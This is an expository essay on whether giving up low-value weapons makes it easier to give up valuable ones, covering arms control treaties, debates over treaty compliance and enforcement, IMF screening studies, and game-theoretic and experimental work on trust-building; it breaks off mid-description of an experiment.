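# Whether giving up low-value technologies makes it easier to give up valuable ones

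## The two claims and what would count as evidence

In arms control and technology governance, restraint is a decision not to develop, hold or use a technology that one could have. States have made many such decisions about weapons since the mid-nineteenth century, mostly by treaty, and companies have more recently made some about artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these decisions concerned things the parties had little use for. Scholars, diplomats and campaigners disagree about whether this easy kind of restraint helps anyone to give up technologies they value.

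The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 contains examples of both kinds, because states attach a separate protocol to it for each type of weapon. The *Protocol on Non-detectable Fragments* (1980) is a single sentence prohibiting weapons that injure mainly "by fragments which in the human body escape detection by X-rays". Glass is the usual example. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, found no sign of serious disagreement over this protocol in accounts of the negotiations. He knew of no army that had fielded such weapons widely, and they offered no special military advantage.

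The same negotiators considered banning anti-personnel landmines but could not agree to do so. Armies had laid hundreds of millions of mines in the Second World War and planned their defences around them, because a minefield slows attackers, steers them towards the defenders' guns and lets fewer soldiers hold a long front. States accepted rules on where to lay mines and how to record them, and Watts notes that they drew these rules largely from emerging military doctrine. A separate treaty, the Ottawa Convention, introduced a full ban only in 1997. By 2015 it had 162 parties, but China, India, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States had not joined.

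### The stepping-stone claim and the selection objection

The stepping-stone claim is that giving up a low-value technology makes giving up a valuable one later more likely. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, call arms control "path dependent". In their account, ancient prohibitions on poison helped lead to the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the campaign against landmines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible. They advise states to start on military AI with "low hanging fruit", such as an agreement on how uncrewed vessels should behave, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Michael Krepon, a veteran analyst of nuclear arms control, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Bombs, Bans, and Norms* (2016) that norms against the deadliest weapons grow in stages, with no shortcuts.

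The strongest form of the claim does not require a ban on a low-value technology to do any good by itself. Its defenders can concede that the ban on glass fragments spared few soldiers or none. They care about its effect on later agreements. Since the first ban requires so little sacrifice, even a small improvement in the odds of later giving up a valuable technology might be worth having.

The selection objection is that parties agree to some bans, and keep them, because they give up little by doing so. The record of such bans therefore does not predict how parties will behave when they would have to give up something valuable. Watts concluded from his survey that states have rarely given up an effective weapon for humanitarian reasons, and he suspected that even the bans on chemical and biological weapons owe as much to the weapons' poor performance as to the suffering they cause. *Is the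 good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the more general argument that states choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken, so a high rate of compliance may reflect only which treaties they chose.

Lamberth and Scharre also hold a version of this view. They point out that states have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible, and conclude that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable. They can hold both positions without contradiction, which suggests that the positions answer different questions.

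Both claims have already come up in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offered the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* with a list of twelve traits, drawn from her own study and from Watts's, that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. The list includes ineffectiveness, the existence of other means to the same end, and violations that others can spot. Only one of the twelve, an active civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. But the list also includes earlier regulation of the same weapon or of similar ones, so Crootof's paper, a leading statement of the selection objection, still allows for a stepping-stone effect.

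### What makes restraint cheap or costly

Restraint is easy when a party gives up little compared with what it would probably have done without the agreement. It is hard when the party gives up something it values and would otherwise pursue. Downs and colleagues also measure a treaty's depth against what the parties would have done without it. Whether restraint is easy or hard does not depend on how cruel the weapon is or how many parties sign.

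This definition classifies measures by how much they require states to give up, regardless of the weapon's general value. Mines were valuable in 1980, but rules that matched how well-run armies already meant to use them required those armies to give up little. Lasers are valuable too, but the 1995 protocol bans only those designed to cause permanent blindness. As Crootof observes, states may still use lasers that kill, or that blind by accident while doing something else. Devices that dazzle an enemy for a short time can often do the same job as the banned ones.

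Negotiators have to judge in advance how much they would lose by giving up a technology, and they can be wrong. In 1899 the powers meeting at The Hague outlawed projectiles that spread poison gas. Lamberth and Scharre note that nobody knew then how useful gas would be in battle. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915 from canisters, which the wording did not cover. The same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When states renewed that ban in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had all joined the first ban, did not ratify the second. Aircraft had arrived in the meantime, and the ban now looked like a greater sacrifice than it had been in 1899.

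How much a party loses by giving up a technology also differs between parties and changes over time. A country without a threatened land border lost little by joining the Ottawa Convention, while South Korea would have lost a good deal. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. With Finland and Poland due to follow, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) counted the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gave 10 January 2026 as Finland's exit date and 20 February as Poland's. The convention's president later listed all five as having left and expressed regret at Poland's decision to produce and use mines again. Judging by their stated reasons, the five left because they now thought they might need mines, not because they had changed their view of what mines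 do to civilians.

People dispute what a weapon was worth even in hindsight. The politics blog Duck of Minerva described blinding lasers as having "considerable military utility", which is hard to reconcile with Crootof's account. Knowing that a ban succeeded also tempts people to conclude that the weapon must have been worthless, which would make the selection objection true by definition. A fair test therefore has to estimate value from evidence that predates the ban, such as budgets, development programmes, deployments and military doctrine. For lasers that evidence is mixed. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development when states negotiated the protocol, though they seem to have been meant mainly to defeat optical equipment rather than eyes.

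### Two questions that the debate merges

Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from confusing a predictive question with a causal one. The predictive question is whether a ban on a valuable technology is more likely to hold when there is a record of bans on low-value ones. The causal question is whether banning a low-value technology itself makes a ban on a valuable one easier to reach or to keep.

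An invented example shows how a ban on a low-value technology can make a later ban on a valuable one more likely to hold, even if a record of such bans doesn't predict success. Suppose twenty pairs of rival states are on fair terms. They directly negotiate a ban on a valuable technology, and eight of the twenty bans hold. Another twenty pairs are on bad terms. They begin with a ban on a low-value technology, because nothing else is possible, and attempt a ban on a valuable one some years later. Eight of those twenty hold too. An observer who compares the groups finds a success rate of 40 per cent in each and correctly reports that a record of bans on low-value technologies predicts nothing. But if the hostile pairs would have succeeded only four times in twenty by going straight to the valuable technology, the earlier ban doubled their chances.

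Conversely, friendly states may sign treaties giving up both low-value and valuable technologies because they are friendly. The treaties on low-value technologies would then predict the treaties on valuable ones very well while contributing nothing to them.

Which question matters depends on who is asking. A government that wants to know whether a rival will keep a promise that requires sacrifice needs the predictive answer. The selection objection is strong here, because a party that keeps a promise it had no wish to break has shown little about how it treats promises it does want to break. A diplomat deciding whether a modest agreement is worth two years of work needs the causal answer. On that question, the objection shows that the record of bans on low-value technologies is poor evidence for an effect, but it doesn't show that there is no effect.

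If there is an effect, something must pass from the cheap case to the costly one, and the name for that here is carry-over. It could take several routes:

- Trust: each side sees the other keep a small promise and becomes more willing to risk a larger one.
- Institutions: a first agreement sets up meetings, secretariats and amendment procedures that later negotiators can use without having to create them.
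- Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement: inspectors learn their trade, and governments get used to admitting them, where little is at stake.
- Taboos: a ban marks one weapon as shameful, and campaigners extend the shame to another that resembles it.

Giving up low-value technologies could also make it harder to give up valuable ones, through substitution. Governments would give up a low-value technology instead of a valuable one, and demand for giving up the valuable one would fall.

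### Why "the cheap ban came first" proves little

Supporters of the stepping-stone claim usually point to cases where a weak rule was followed some years later by a strong one. Almost every strong rule has some weaker rule before it, so such cases would be common even if the weak rule never helped.

At least three different accounts of the landmine case fit the same dates. In the first, the 1980 mines protocol drew governments into discussing mines, and its parent convention provided for the review conferences where they discussed them again in the mid-1990s. In the second, the protocol had no effect, and the ban came from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of private organisations formed in 1992, with help from the Red Cross and a group of sympathetic states. In the third, the protocol was an obstacle. The 1980 convention requires every party to consent to a new protocol,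 and according to the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation*, states and campaigners moved to another forum because that one could not reach a prohibition.

Long gaps weaken the inference further. Krepon's main example is poison gas, where seven decades separate the Geneva Protocol of 1925 from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The protocol held on the battlefields of the Second World War, but several states had reserved the right to retaliate in kind when they signed it, and Krepon himself says that stockpiles and the ability to strike back reinforced the norm. We can't tell from the order of events how much of the restraint came from the rule and how much from fear of reprisal.

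Documents are better evidence. If a later treaty repeats articles from an earlier one, if its inspectors work from the earlier manuals, or if cabinet papers record that ministers accepted a clause because they had already operated under a similar one, then the earlier arrangement saved people work on the later one. Speeches that cite a precedent are weaker evidence, because advocates will cite whatever helps their case.

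To avoid counting only successes, researchers can compare them with cases where states took the easy first step but not the harder second one, or the second without the first. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, states have also debated small-calibre bullets, fuel-air explosives, cluster munitions and flechettes (small metal darts), but according to Watts they had not reached consensus on any of these by 2015. Anyone who credits the easy start in 1980 for the convention's later ban on blinding lasers has to weigh these failures too. It would also help to know how often states have agreed to give up valuable weapons without first giving up low-value ones. Because there are few cases and every weapon is different, these comparisons can make a claim more or less likely but cannot settle it.

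Controlled experiments can rule out selection effects by randomly assigning some pairs of players to begin with small stakes and others to begin with large ones. Any later difference in cooperation then cannot come from the kind of people who choose to start small. However, players risking a few dollars in a laboratory are very different from governments or companies.

Any method should measure success by whether parties keep an agreement when they would gain by breaking it. In 1936 states reaffirmed a rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first seeing to the safety of the crews, but Watts quotes the judgement that at least two powers departed from it in an "instant and unhesitating" way. A study that counted signatures would record that rule as a successful agreement to give up something valuable. An early rule that parties broke may still deserve a second assessment,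 based on how later negotiators used it.

The table gives the main sequences, with the year in which states adopted each step.

| Subject | Earlier step and what it forbade | Later step and what it forbade |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 1868: explosive projectiles under 400 grams | 1899: bullets that expand in the body |
| Attack from the air | 1899: dropping explosives from balloons, for five years | 1907: the same, renewed with fewer major powers |
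| Chemical and biological weapons | 1925: use of either in war; 1972: making and holding biological weapons | 1993: making, holding and using chemical weapons |
| Nuclear tests | 1963: tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 1996: all nuclear test explosions |
| Mines and cluster munitions | 1980, amended 1996: certain ways of laying mines | 1997: anti-personnel mines; 2008: cluster munitions |
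| Lasers and autonomous weapons | 1995: lasers designed to blind permanently | Proposed: weapons that choose and attack targets without human control |
| Ozone layer | 1985: nothing (a framework for research and cooperation) | 1987: production and use of certain chemicals above set limits |
| Climate | 1992: nothing (a general aim of stabilising greenhouse gases) | 1997: emissions above set limits, for listed developed countries |

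## Why agreements that are kept tend to be cheap ones

The selection objection comes from a debate about whether international agreements need punishment to work. In the early 1990s, a group of political scientists and international lawyers studied how states behave under regulatory treaties and reported that states mostly comply, and that enforcement has little to do with it. Downs and colleagues called this group the managerial school because its members thought lapses should be managed more than punished.

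### The managerial view

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two leading members of the school, attributed most breaches to vague treaty language, governments' lack of means to carry out what they promised, and social or economic changes that no government controls, rather than to "deliberate defiance of the legal standard". They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They argued that a government expects to gain less from a violation if it expects others to notice, even if nobody would impose a sanction.

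The school also had practical reasons for distrusting punishment. Sanctions work best against weak countries, and only major powers can impose them alone, which makes them look illegitimate. A state that responds to a violation by also breaking the treaty hurts the parties that kept it, often without hurting the offender enough to change its behaviour. The responding state may also need the offender's support later.

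If the managerial school is right, the stepping-stone claim is easy to defend. Governments would comply with demanding treaties for much the same reasons that they comply with undemanding ones, as long as they had help with the practical problems.

In their reply, Downs and colleagues accepted that the school's descriptive findings were "largely correct" but disputed the conclusions it drew from them. They told a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But she has not looked at what they played, and an orchestra short of rehearsal time will choose Haydn over Mahler to avoid embarrassing itself.

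A treaty's depth corresponds to musical difficulty in this comparison. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating depth by comparing what the treaty requires with conditions at signing, or with the trend in the years before. They admit that both measures are crude.

### A model of tariff cuts

Downs and colleagues used a simple model of trade to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two states each set a tariff on the other's goods. Each government gains from its own tariff, such as through support from the industries it protects, and loses from the other's. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each government does best in the short run by raising its tariff, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept tariffs low.

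In their example, both states charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. A state that cheats raises its own tariff again and, for one period, still benefits from the other's lower tariff. The other state then abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, during which both tariffs return to 100 per cent. The discount factor is 0.95, so a gain one period from now counts for 95 per cent of the same gain today, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 per cent.

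The treaty holds if cheating costs more than it brings in. In symbols, let G be what a state gains from the treaty in each period, and T the extra amount it could get by cheating for one period. With n periods of punishment, the treaty survives as long as

T ≤ (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ) × G.

Two periods of punishment make the bracket about 1.85, which Downs and colleagues found sufficient to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Permanent punishment raises it to 19, but even that can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 per cent, which leaves both tariffs at nearly 63 per cent. Both states would like a deeper cut, but neither could trust the other to keep to it, because the immediate gain from cheating would exceed the total later loss from punishment.

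The limit arises because T grows faster than G as the cut deepens. Each state's preferred tariff is 100 per cent, and its payoff is nearly flat around that point, so lowering its tariff by a point or two reduces its payoff very little. It benefits from the other side's cut from the first percentage point. A very small treaty therefore offers a real gain and little reason to cheat. As the cut deepens, each state moves further from the tariff it would choose, and going back becomes more attractive. Under the approximate payoff function in the paper's appendix, doubling a small cut roughly doubles the gain from the treaty but quadruples the temptation to cheat.

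These percentages follow from the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose for their example and are not estimates for real tariffs. Other payoffs would give a different ceiling. A punishment is large enough if the cheater loses at least as much from it as the violation brought in. It doesn't have to come from a court or a formal sanction. The other side could drop a linked agreement, one country could take a trade measure, or there could be a ruling under domestic law.

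The model does not explain why governments settle for weak penalties, but Downs and colleagues think that leaders prefer them. In a recession, or after a foreign competitor makes a technical breakthrough, an industry may reward protection so generously that a leader wants to break the rules. Leaders can't predict when this will happen, so they agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they badly need to.

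### How deep the agreements were

To test their argument, Downs and colleagues looked at US arms control agreements since 1945. The best-known nuclear agreements of the 1970s, which came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, turned out to be shallow. In the interim agreement of 1972, the two countries froze the number of their land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. Both could add missiles on submarines, and they accepted few limits on improving existing weapons.

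The second agreement, SALT II, required real reductions in launchers and bombers. But it allowed a 40 per cent increase by 1985 in land-based missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Total nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles permitted on each bomber, could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat noted a "remarkable compatibility" between these limits and what the two sides already planned to build, so complying with SALT required little change to their procurement plans.

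Downs and colleagues concede that the agreements of 1987 to 1991 are harder to fit into their argument. The INF treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe cut armies dramatically, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, all without provisions for enforcement. They answer that these cuts look deep when compared with the earlier behaviour of a Soviet system that had ceased to exist. They say nobody would measure NATO's achievement by comparing Germany's conduct in the war with its conduct afterwards. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because no voluntary agreement can count as deep if a government's change of heart is always a reason to call its treaty shallow.

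Downs and colleagues use the Washington Naval Treaty, which came into force in 1923, as their example of an ambitious arms treaty with weak enforcement. It limited the size of warships, and scholars of arms control regard it as both unusually bold and unusually badly kept. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, as did an Italian cruiser. Two American aircraft carriers were closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000. Vague wording explains some of Japan's other breaches, such as its fortification of Pacific islands, but Downs and colleagues do not believe it explains the oversized ships.

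Trade and European integration offer a better test, because in each case governments tightened the same set of rules over several decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments cut trade barriers much further in the Uruguay Round, they also created the World Trade Organization, where rulings and retaliation take effect unless every member objects. European governments strengthened the European Court of Justice's power to monitor and punish violations while negotiating the closer union of the Maastricht Treaty. Enforcement grew as cooperation deepened in both cases, as the model predicts.

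Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of multilateral environmental agreements. This fits the model well, but it has the same selection problem that he found in the managerial school's work. Strong penalties may have made deep commitments possible, or governments that already wanted deep commitments may not have objected to strong penalties.

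Oil pollution from tankers shows in more detail how enforcement can matter. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry. Compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The managerial school credited this success to transparency. Downs and colleagues reply that transparency improved compliance by making detention possible.

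### Whether treaties constrain states or screen them

These cases can't show how much of a state's good behaviour a treaty causes. Several political scientists have tried to measure this for one rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's treaty promises not to restrict everyday payments abroad, so that firms can get the currency they need to pay foreign bills. The article is useful for measuring this because members choose whether and when to accept it, and the Fund doesn't reward acceptance or directly punish refusal.

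Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that accepting the article puts a government's reputation at stake, because investors and traders may take their business elsewhere if it breaks a public legal promise. She used yearly records for up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997 and controlled for economic conditions such as growth and trade volatility. Signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable non-signatories.

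Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same records. In the raw data, signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of country-years and non-signatories in 76. But most of the improvement came before signing, as the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the previous four years. The Fund had urged members to remove their restrictions before they signed. Von Stein likened comparing the two groups to judging a drug after letting patients decide whether to take it.

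Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, do not appear in any dataset. Von Stein therefore jointly estimated three equations, for whether a state signs, whether signatories impose restrictions, and whether non-signatories do. Her method allows unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restrictions. Among signatories the correlation was strong, and whatever led a state to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. Once she allowed for this, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 points in a country's first year without restrictions and by almost nothing after that. A standard analysis would have put the effect at 23 points in the second year. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens states, because preparing to sign takes effort that uncommitted governments will not make.

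In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both attract governments already inclined to comply and constrain them after they sign. A government may sign in good faith, face an unforeseen crisis, and then keep its promise only because breaking it would damage its reputation. Governments may also liberalise early because they intend to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement seen before signing.

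They also objected to von Stein's statistics. One of her variables marked the years after a state had signed. Only signatories have such years, so the variable predicted signing perfectly, which makes estimates from this type of model unreliable. When they removed only her correction for hidden selection, the estimated effect one year after a country's last restriction rose only from about 13 to about 16 points. Most of the gap between her result and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, mainly how each modelled the time since a country last restricted payments.

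For their own estimate, they paired countries that signed with countries that did not but had looked similar beforehand, including in their record of restrictions and their openness to foreign capital. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signings. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small or very large. They also acknowledged that matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between the countries.

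In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) returned to the dispute with a method that allows for hidden influences, as von Stein's does, but relies less on assumptions about their statistical form. They first tested several methods on simulated data with a built-in hidden influence. Matching missed the true effect by 41 to 145 per cent, while their own method missed it by no more than 7 per cent. They then applied their method to the IMF records and found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points among signatories and would have reduced it by 10.5 points among non-signatories. They read the difference as evidence of screening, since the states that signed had less to change. The effect was much smaller than the one Simmons had found but lasted longer.

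By their estimate, which is probably the best of the four, both sides were partly right. The treaty changed behaviour a little, but a simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories exaggerates the change several times over. Most countries had already made the difficult changes by the time they accepted Article VIII, so by Downs and colleagues' measure the commitment was shallow for them when they signed. The IMF studies therefore provide little evidence about promises to stop doing something that a government still wants to do.

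### What follows for early agreements

The selection objection means that we cannot use the rate at which states keep undemanding treaties to predict how they will treat demanding ones. Adding more undemanding treaties would not help, because states selected all of them in the same way.

Selection can also make treaties look worse than they are. Some researchers have found that states that join human rights treaties are more likely to commit abuses than states that do not. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu argues that this probably reflects which states join rather than the effect of joining. If so, the bias runs in the opposite direction from the IMF case. Knowing that selection occurred is therefore not enough to estimate how large a treaty's true effect is.

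The IMF studies are also limited as evidence for the stepping-stone claim, because they measure only whether a promise changes what a government does about the subject of that promise. None of them follows governments from an easy agreement to a harder one to see whether the first made the second more likely.

Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation "may begin with agreements that require little enforcement", but argue that deeper cooperation usually requires dealing with stronger reasons to cheat. Downs later explained that young institutions start this way because, when mistrust is high, governments find it easiest to agree on things that nobody gains by breaking, such as statements of principle or a place to hold talks. He was also responding to a group he called transformationalists, who hold a view close to the stepping-stone claim. They believe that states which join an undemanding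 regime will deliberate, share information and gradually accept more demanding commitments. Downs doubted this because evidence from 21 environmental agreements did not suggest that such regimes reliably move their members towards deeper cooperation. He thought that changes in relative prices did more to drive progress than discussion among the members.

Even if progress from easy agreements to harder ones is unreliable, an easy agreement could still help, and the tariff model shows how. The ceiling of 37.19 per cent holds only while the payoffs, the discount factor and the time it takes to notice cheating stay the same. Suppose an earlier, easier agreement had left behind inspectors who could spot a violation in half the time. Each period in the model would then be half as long, and the discount factor per period would rise from 0.95 to about 0.975. Endless punishment would outweigh a temptation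 to cheat of up to about 38 times the gain per period from cooperating, up from 19, so the two states could sustain a deeper cut. Supporters of the stepping-stone claim therefore have to show that an early agreement changed something in that calculation, such as how soon cheating is detected or how the other side responds.

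## What small concessions do for trust: theory and experiments

An early agreement could change how each side expects the other to behave, and a government that expects good faith will take larger risks. The American psychologist Charles Osgood built a strategy on this idea. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he described the Cold War arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke new threats from the other, and he proposed reversing it so that each side's concessions would prompt concessions from the other. He called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction.

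### Osgood's graduated concessions

Under GRIT, one government begins alone by declaring that it intends to reduce tension. It announces a small concession in advance and invites the rival to reciprocate. It then makes the concession on the promised date, even if the rival has promised nothing. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger and riskier. If the rival takes advantage, the first government resists that move and then returns to the programme. Osgood wanted the concessions to differ in kind, so that they wouldn't all weaken the same part of a country's defences, and wanted the government to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout.

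Announcements matter because a rival can easily misread an unannounced concession. A government that withdraws a division without comment may be saving money or moving the troops elsewhere. If it named the division and the date beforehand, the rival can check both and knows the move was deliberate.

GRIT still has advocates, who usually cite the 1963 nuclear test ban as an example of it. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* proposed it as an alternative to escalation in Ukraine. But a government that planned to cheat later could also make small, well-advertised concessions, so Osgood's method needs some account of why a rival should believe the concessions are sincere.

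### When a concession is worth believing

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how concessions build trust in work published in 2000 and 2005. In his model, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate with a cooperative partner, while an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit one. Neither state knows which kind it faces. A concession builds trust only if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by copying it.

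Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy. The rival then takes a step that 95 per cent of trustworthy states and 95 per cent of untrustworthy states would take. The government learns nothing about whether its rival is trustworthy, so its estimate stays at 50 per cent. Signing the ban on glass fragments was probably such a step.

Now suppose that 90 per cent of trustworthy states would take the step but only 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 states of each kind, 90 trustworthy and 30 untrustworthy ones would take it, so 90 of the 120 states that take it are trustworthy. Seeing a state take the step therefore raises the government's belief that the state is trustworthy from 50 to 75 per cent. A second, separate step with the same odds would raise it to 90 per cent, while ten more steps of the earlier kind would have left it at 50.

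A rival's refusal to make even a small concession can be informative. If 99 per cent of trustworthy states and 95 per cent of untrustworthy ones would agree to a ban, a government that sees a 50 per cent chance that a rival is trustworthy should raise that estimate only to 51 per cent if the rival agrees, but cut it to about 17 per cent if the rival refuses. Bans on low-value technologies may therefore help governments identify the worst partners, but not the good ones.

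Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that useful concessions exist. They argue that states must assume the worst about each other, because any concession is either so safe that a hostile state would copy it or so dangerous that a peaceful state would not risk it. Kydd replied that there is always a concession between these extremes. Both kinds of state lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only an untrustworthy state gives up a gain by not exploiting the other. A trustworthy state is therefore always a little more willing to take the risk. He concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", as long as they choose the right first step.

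### How large the first step has to be

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's model into a laboratory game. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, see each other's choice, and then choose again. In the second round, a trustworthy player gets $1 if both cooperate and $0.67 for exploiting a cooperative partner. For an untrustworthy player, these two amounts are swapped. Both types get $0.33 if neither player cooperates and nothing for cooperating alone. First-round payoffs are these amounts multiplied by a factor s, which sets the stakes of the first round relative to the second.

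The payoffs determine which first steps can work. Let t be the probability that the other player is trustworthy. By cooperating in the first round, an untrustworthy player gives up 33 cents times s, whatever the other does. In return, it may fool a trustworthy partner into cooperating in the second round, which is worth an extra 67 cents with probability t. Copying therefore doesn't pay if

s ≥ 2t.

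A trustworthy player who cooperates in the first round gains 33 cents times s if the partner is trustworthy and loses the same amount if not. It also gains 67 cents in the second round if the partner is trustworthy, because the two have then identified each other. The risk is worth taking if

s × (1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.

When the level of trust, t, is one third, the first round must be at least two thirds as important as the second, and no more than twice as important. If it is less than two thirds as important, untrustworthy players will copy the concession at least some of the time. At this level of trust, a ban only a tenth as important as the one the parties really want would therefore be far too small to be fully convincing.

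Lower trust calls for a smaller first step. When t is 0.1, s must lie between 0.20 and 0.25. An untrustworthy player then has less reason to pose as trustworthy, because it will probably find nobody to exploit. But the range of suitable steps also narrows. When t is 0.01, s must lie between 0.0200 and about 0.0204, and no diplomat could judge the value of a concession that finely. A suitable step always exists in the model, as Kydd says, but governments that deeply distrust each other would probably fail to find it.

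### A test of Kydd's model

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University, collecting 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer paired players at random. Each player learned their own type and the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round multiplier varied from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were correct, and stated how sure they were.

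The results matched Kydd's theory. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of all cooperative first moves, so a cooperative move was weak evidence of trustworthiness. At the highest stakes, their share was nearly 85 per cent, but few players risked cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate. Players' stated trust in a partner also rose less after a cooperative move when the stakes were low. This is a problem for GRIT, because Osgood relied on a small first concession to start the exchange.

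The effect was smaller than the theory predicted. Even at the best multiplier, 0.6, only a little over 40 per cent of trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round. With high initial trust and medium stakes, the most favourable combination, 54 per cent cooperated, where the theory predicted 100. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even after medium stakes. Initial distrust was a serious obstacle in the laboratory, although Kydd had argued that it need not prevent reassurance.

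Much of the shortfall came from excessive pessimism, and more practice didn't help. When a trustworthy player stood to gain by cooperating in the first round, players defected 43 per cent of the time. With high trust and a multiplier of 0.6, they could expect 91 cents from cooperating in that round and 65 cents from refusing. Players who refused also learned less from their partners' good behaviour. They guessed their partners' types correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

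Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that students may be less careful than foreign ministers. If so, real governments might behave more as the theory predicts. But unlike governments, the students knew the exact odds and payoffs and saw every move. The experiment supports the stepping-stone claim for first steps that involve real sacrifice, but undermines it for those that involve the least.

### Watson's reason for starting small

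The economist Joel Watson gives a different reason to begin with little at stake. In his models, two partners choose how much to risk together and whether to betray each other, and neither knows the other's character. *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that they generally do best to start with low stakes and let them grow. As in Kydd's model, good partners can reach cooperation however pessimistic they are at first.

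Starting small limits the damage from a betrayal while partners learn whether they can trust each other. In a hypothetical partnership, each side earns 1 a year for every unit at stake, but if one side betrays the other, the victim loses 5 per unit and the relationship ends. Half of all partners will betray. Starting with 100 units therefore carries an even chance of losing 500. Starting with 10 units for a year reduces the possible loss to 50, but forgoes 90 in earnings if the partner turns out to be good. On average, starting small avoids 225 in losses and forgoes 45 in earnings.

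This works only if bad partners reveal themselves while the stakes are low. A bad partner who expects the stakes to jump to 100 next year will behave well this year and betray then. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the tariff model, a bad partner who is sure of being trusted next year will delay betrayal whenever the stakes are due to rise by more than about 5 per cent. At that pace, the stakes would take about 45 steps to grow tenfold. They can rise faster if the bad partner fears that the other side will betray first, because then waiting is risky.

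The schedule also has to be believable. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, good and bad partners quickly reveal which they are. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) also has partners start small, but they can renegotiate the plan, so it must hold up when they do, and they reveal their types more slowly. For a treaty, this suggests that fixed dates for tightening the rules could be more useful than a promise to review them.

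Every version of the argument requires the stakes to rise. If they always stay low, a bad partner never has a reason to reveal itself by cheating, and cooperating with a good one never yields much. A ban on a worthless weapon that puts nothing at risk, with no further agreement planned, is therefore a poor example of starting small in Watson's sense.

### Dividing the stakes between two rounds

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested how small the start should be. In their experiment, 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin each played 20 two-round games, each with a different partner. In each round, a player could either pull a sum of points towards themselves or push three times as much to the other player. This is a prisoners' dilemma like the one in the tariff model, with pulling as the selfish choice. The sums available to pull in the two rounds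 always added up to 10 points, and a computer varied the split.

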